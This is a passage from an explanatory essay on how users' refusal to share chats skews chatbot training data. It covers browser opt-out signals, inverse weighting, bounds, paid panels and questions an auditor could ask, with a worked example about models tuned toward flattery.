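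A chatbot company could copy the pause button and the delay. But a user who forgets to delete a chat about her illness has not explicitly agreed to share it, so a company in Europe would still need to ask about sensitive chats or filter them out. The company would also lose more chats on some topics than on others, as it does with temporary chats.

No version of this gives the nurse's sister a say when a chat mentions her divorce. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar problem with AI assistants in private messaging apps. It recommends leaving the assistants off until people opt in, and lists consent from the whole group as a matter that needs careful thought.

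### One signal from the browser or device

A person could instead refuse training once, for every chatbot. Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that asks websites not to sell or share the user's data, shows that such a signal can work on a large scale. W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026) records that more than 385,000 websites declare they comply with it, and that at least five American states require it by law. In 2025, Amazon received about 349.5 million requests to opt out of advertising based on people's activity across different services, most of them from visits with the setting already on.

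California will require all browsers to offer an opt-out signal by 1 January 2027. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, argues in *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026) that opting out one website at a time can be exhausting.

The Global Privacy Control signal does not stop a chatbot company from training its own models on user data. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) defines it as a request not to pass data to other parties or use it for advertising across websites. California's law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 566*, covers only the sale and sharing of data, so lawmakers would have to add training as a separate purpose.

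The European Commission proposed letting people save their cookie preferences in a browser or operating system, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The member states deleted the requirement that websites obey these saved preferences. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that a coalition of 19 groups wants Parliament to restore it, with binding preferences that people can set separately for each company and purpose. If AI training were one of those purposes, a user could refuse it everywhere except at a chatbot she wanted to help.

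With a signal that applies across products, people don't have to find a different menu in each one. In the cookie experiment, one personal choice for all sites served users best. But companies could lose more data with a signal than with any other design, especially if a browser maker turned it on by default.

A browser signal is better suited to refusing training than to consenting to it. A person who once told her browser to allow training everywhere would not have agreed to a specific use by a specific company, and the absence of a signal doesn't show consent either. Chatbot apps on phones pose a practical difficulty because they don't run in a browser. The operating system would have to send the signal, and the company would have to link it to the user's account.

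### Weighting the chats that people share

Separating consent from a feature improves the quality of consent but can make the data less representative, because some reluctant people had agreed only to keep the feature. A company can try to correct this by giving more weight to data from people in underrepresented groups.

The usual way to correct the skew is inverse propensity weighting, which *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) explains for recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. If a person shares her data with probability p, the company gives the data she shares a weight of 1/p. Her expected contribution is then p × 1/p = 1, the same as everyone else's. This works only if the company has the right value of p and p is above zero, because a group that shares nothing provides no data to weight.

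In the earlier example, group A preferred the frank answer 80% of the time, and group B preferred the flattering one 70% of the time. Suppose the groups are equally large, but only 30% of group A allows training, compared with 90% of group B. If every user who shares makes one comparison, group A supplies a quarter of the data, and flattery wins 57.5% of comparisons. The inverse weights are 1/0.3 and 1/0.9. Scaled so that they average 1, they become 2 for group A and 0.67 for group B:

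0.25 × 2 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.67 × 70% = 45%

That is the result the company would get if everyone shared, so the frank answer wins again.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends more on fewer people. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, where w is each comparison's weight:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

For 100 comparisons, this gives 100² / 133 = 75, so weighting reduces the effective sample by a quarter. If group A supplied only 1% of the comparisons, each would need a weight of 50, and the effective sample would be about 4. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) lists this instability as one of the method's limitations, along with inaccurate estimates of p.

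Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested a related kind of weighting in preference tuning. They used comparisons from 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset and weighted each person by their chance of being picked for a panel that matched American adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. An AI judge ranked the tuned models' answers using principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, a small but statistically clear improvement.

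A model tuned only on the choices of one such panel, with 145 members and a tenth of the comparisons, beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time. This suggests a small, balanced dataset can be better than a large, skewed one.

However, Sana and colleagues also prove that weighting has the same objective as training on these panels, averaged over many random draws. Better representation alone therefore doesn't explain why the panel did so much better than the weights. They drew only one panel, so the result may be partly luck, and the panel's model was trained on each comparison many more times. Only 56 of the 145 members were in the United States, which also shows that matching people on traits can be a loose substitute for matching them on views.

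### When sharers differ from refusers

Weighting assumes that the members of a group who share are like those who refuse. Suppose this is false for group A. The group as a whole still prefers frankness 80% of the time, but the members who allow training prefer it only 60% of the time. They therefore choose flattery in 40% of comparisons, and the weighted result is:

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 70% = 55%

The weights bring the estimate down from 62.5%, closer to the correct figure of 45%, but it still favors flattery. With the same tuning settings as before, the model would flatter 88% of the time, instead of the 12% that the correct figure would produce.

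The company sees that group A is underrepresented and corrects for that perfectly, but it can't detect from its training data that the group's members who refused consent prefer frankness about 89% of the time.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which weighting removed only part of a skew, though the data come from an AI model's answers and not from people. A score calculated only on problems the model got right was about 7 percentage points higher than the score on all the problems. Weighting by the number of steps in each problem removed 23% of that gap, and a more flexible version removed 34%. A company that can't use refusers' chats couldn't check its weighting this way, because the check requires the full data.

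Weighting the data to correct for who shares it also doesn't correct for which answers attract feedback. People may copy a useful fact but rarely copy a comforting reply, even if they liked it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, simulated this problem with three sets of rated answers. Ordinary inverse weighting made the reward model slightly better on two sets and worse on the third. On that set, the model explained 12% of the variation in people's true preferences without weighting and 6% with it.

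Wang and colleagues' own method also estimates how likely it is that a user who gave no feedback liked the answer. It explained 31% of the variation in that third set, and also did best on the other two. But the result is guaranteed to be unbiased only if those estimates are right. The researchers could check them more easily than a real company can, because they had the original ratings.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

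A company can't see the choices of people who refuse to share their data, but it can calculate how much those choices could change the overall result. In group A, 30% of people share their data and 40% of those choose flattery, or 12% of the group. The other 70% could all choose frankness or all choose flattery, so the true figure lies between 12% and 82%. The same calculation for group B gives a range of 63% to 73%. Across both groups, people would choose flattery in between 37.5% and 77.5% of comparisons.

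This range includes the correct figure of 45%, but it also includes 50%, so it doesn't show which answer most people prefer. The range is 40 points wide because 40% of all users are missing from the data. If only 5% refused, it would be 5 points wide and would often show which answer most people prefer. Bounds have the advantage of needing no assumptions about why people refuse.

Sensitivity analysis asks how different the refusers would have to be to change the result. Suppose group B's refusers are like its sharers, while group A's refusers choose flattery less often than its sharers by some number of percentage points, d. Group A's refusers are 35% of all users, so:

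flattery's share = 55% − 0.35 × d

The frank answer wins once d exceeds about 14 points, so the company has to judge whether a gap that large is plausible. It could compare people who allowed training at once with people who agreed only when asked again months later, since the second group may be more like the refusers. If those two groups differ by 10 points, a gap of 14 among refusers would be plausible. The company should then get better evidence instead of letting users' comparisons decide how much the model flatters people.

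### Paid panels and donated chats

The most direct evidence would come from the refusers themselves. The company could pick 500 of group A's refusers at random and pay them to compare answers to invented questions, without using any of their chats. If all of them took part, about 11% would choose flattery, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Combining them with the sharers gives the right figure for group A:

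0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 11% = 20%

If half of them declined, the company would again have to rely on bounds, although with fewer people missing.

Lin evaluates a similar strategy of paying a random sample of customers enough that nearly all of them share their data. This works best when a company trains one model for everyone, as chatbot developers do, and helps little when the company wants to profile individuals. In Lin's experiment, a representative sample of demographic details could cost as much as $29.72 per person. At that price, data from 10,000 people would cost about $300,000, which is little for a large developer. Real chats would probably cost more, and some people won't sell their data at any price.

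Panels are better at judging matters of taste than at supplying realistic tasks. A paid panel member can say which sick-leave letter sounds better but may never write the kind of muddled, urgent request that the nurse typed after a night shift. A company could therefore use consenting users' chats to find tasks and mistakes, and a representative panel to judge tone.

Donated chats give outside researchers material that only companies would otherwise have. The ShareLM collection holds more than 2.3 million conversations with over 40 models, though most of the conversations come from existing public datasets. An optional form asks donors for their age, country and gender, which researchers could use to weight the chats. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the ShareLM extension still has few users. People willing to publish their chats are probably even less typical than people who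 allow training, so donations are more useful for checking a company's claims than for correcting its data.

### Learning about people who refused

Every correction for people who refuse training requires some information about them, which they may not want to give. Sana and colleagues needed each person's religion and ethnicity, which are both special category data under the GDPR. People who refuse training are probably also less willing to fill in a form about their religion or ethnicity.

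Besides using the account records they already hold, companies could include a marker for refused consent in models that predict, for example, who will cancel a subscription. Lin found that such a marker reduced bias in a model of customers' behaviour. For a chatbot, it could show that people who refuse are less satisfied, but not which answers they would have liked.

Privacy-preserving summaries can reveal which topics are missing. In one method, randomised response, the app on each refuser's phone checks whether that week's chats included a health question, then flips a virtual coin. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it sends "yes" or "no" at random. A "yes" from the nurse's phone doesn't prove that she asked a health question. If 40% of phones send "yes", the company can subtract the 25% it expects from random answers and double the remaining 15% to estimate a true rate of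 30%.

With this protection, the company needs about four and a half times as many answers for the same precision. It should also tell users about the count, because someone who refused training may not mind a noisy "yes" or "no" but may still object to software scanning her chats to produce it.

### What an auditor should ask

An auditor, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator, could request the following from a company.

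| Request | What the answer would show |
|---|---|
| The share of users who have seen the training setting, and how many of them allow training | If few have seen it, a low refusal rate is weak evidence of willingness |
| Sharing rates by country, plan, length of use and design of the request | Gaps between groups show who is missing; gaps between designs tested on similar users show how far the design decides the result |
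| Sharing rates with the tie removed, ideally from a randomised test | A large fall means many people agreed only to keep the feature; no fall means the company gains little data from the tie |
| The topics of chats lost to filters, deletion and temporary chats | Gaps that counting users would miss |
| The share of users' chats in the tuning data, and the weight of each feedback signal | If both are tiny, the skew probably matters little; a small share with a large weight could still matter |
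| Test results for the same model tuned with and without data from a representative panel that includes refusers | Whether the skew changes the model's answers, and in which direction |
| The same figures for several successive models | Whether the skew is growing |

An auditor with little time could start with the tuning data. If users' chats barely influence the model, there is little skew to correct, and the remaining questions are about consent. Even if separating consent from features doesn't change how many users share their chats, a company that relies on consent in Europe still has to prove that people gave it freely.

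The auditor should also ask for the underlying counts and the chance to rerun the tests. Otherwise, the auditor would be relying on the company's own results, as the Canadian regulators partly did with OpenAI.
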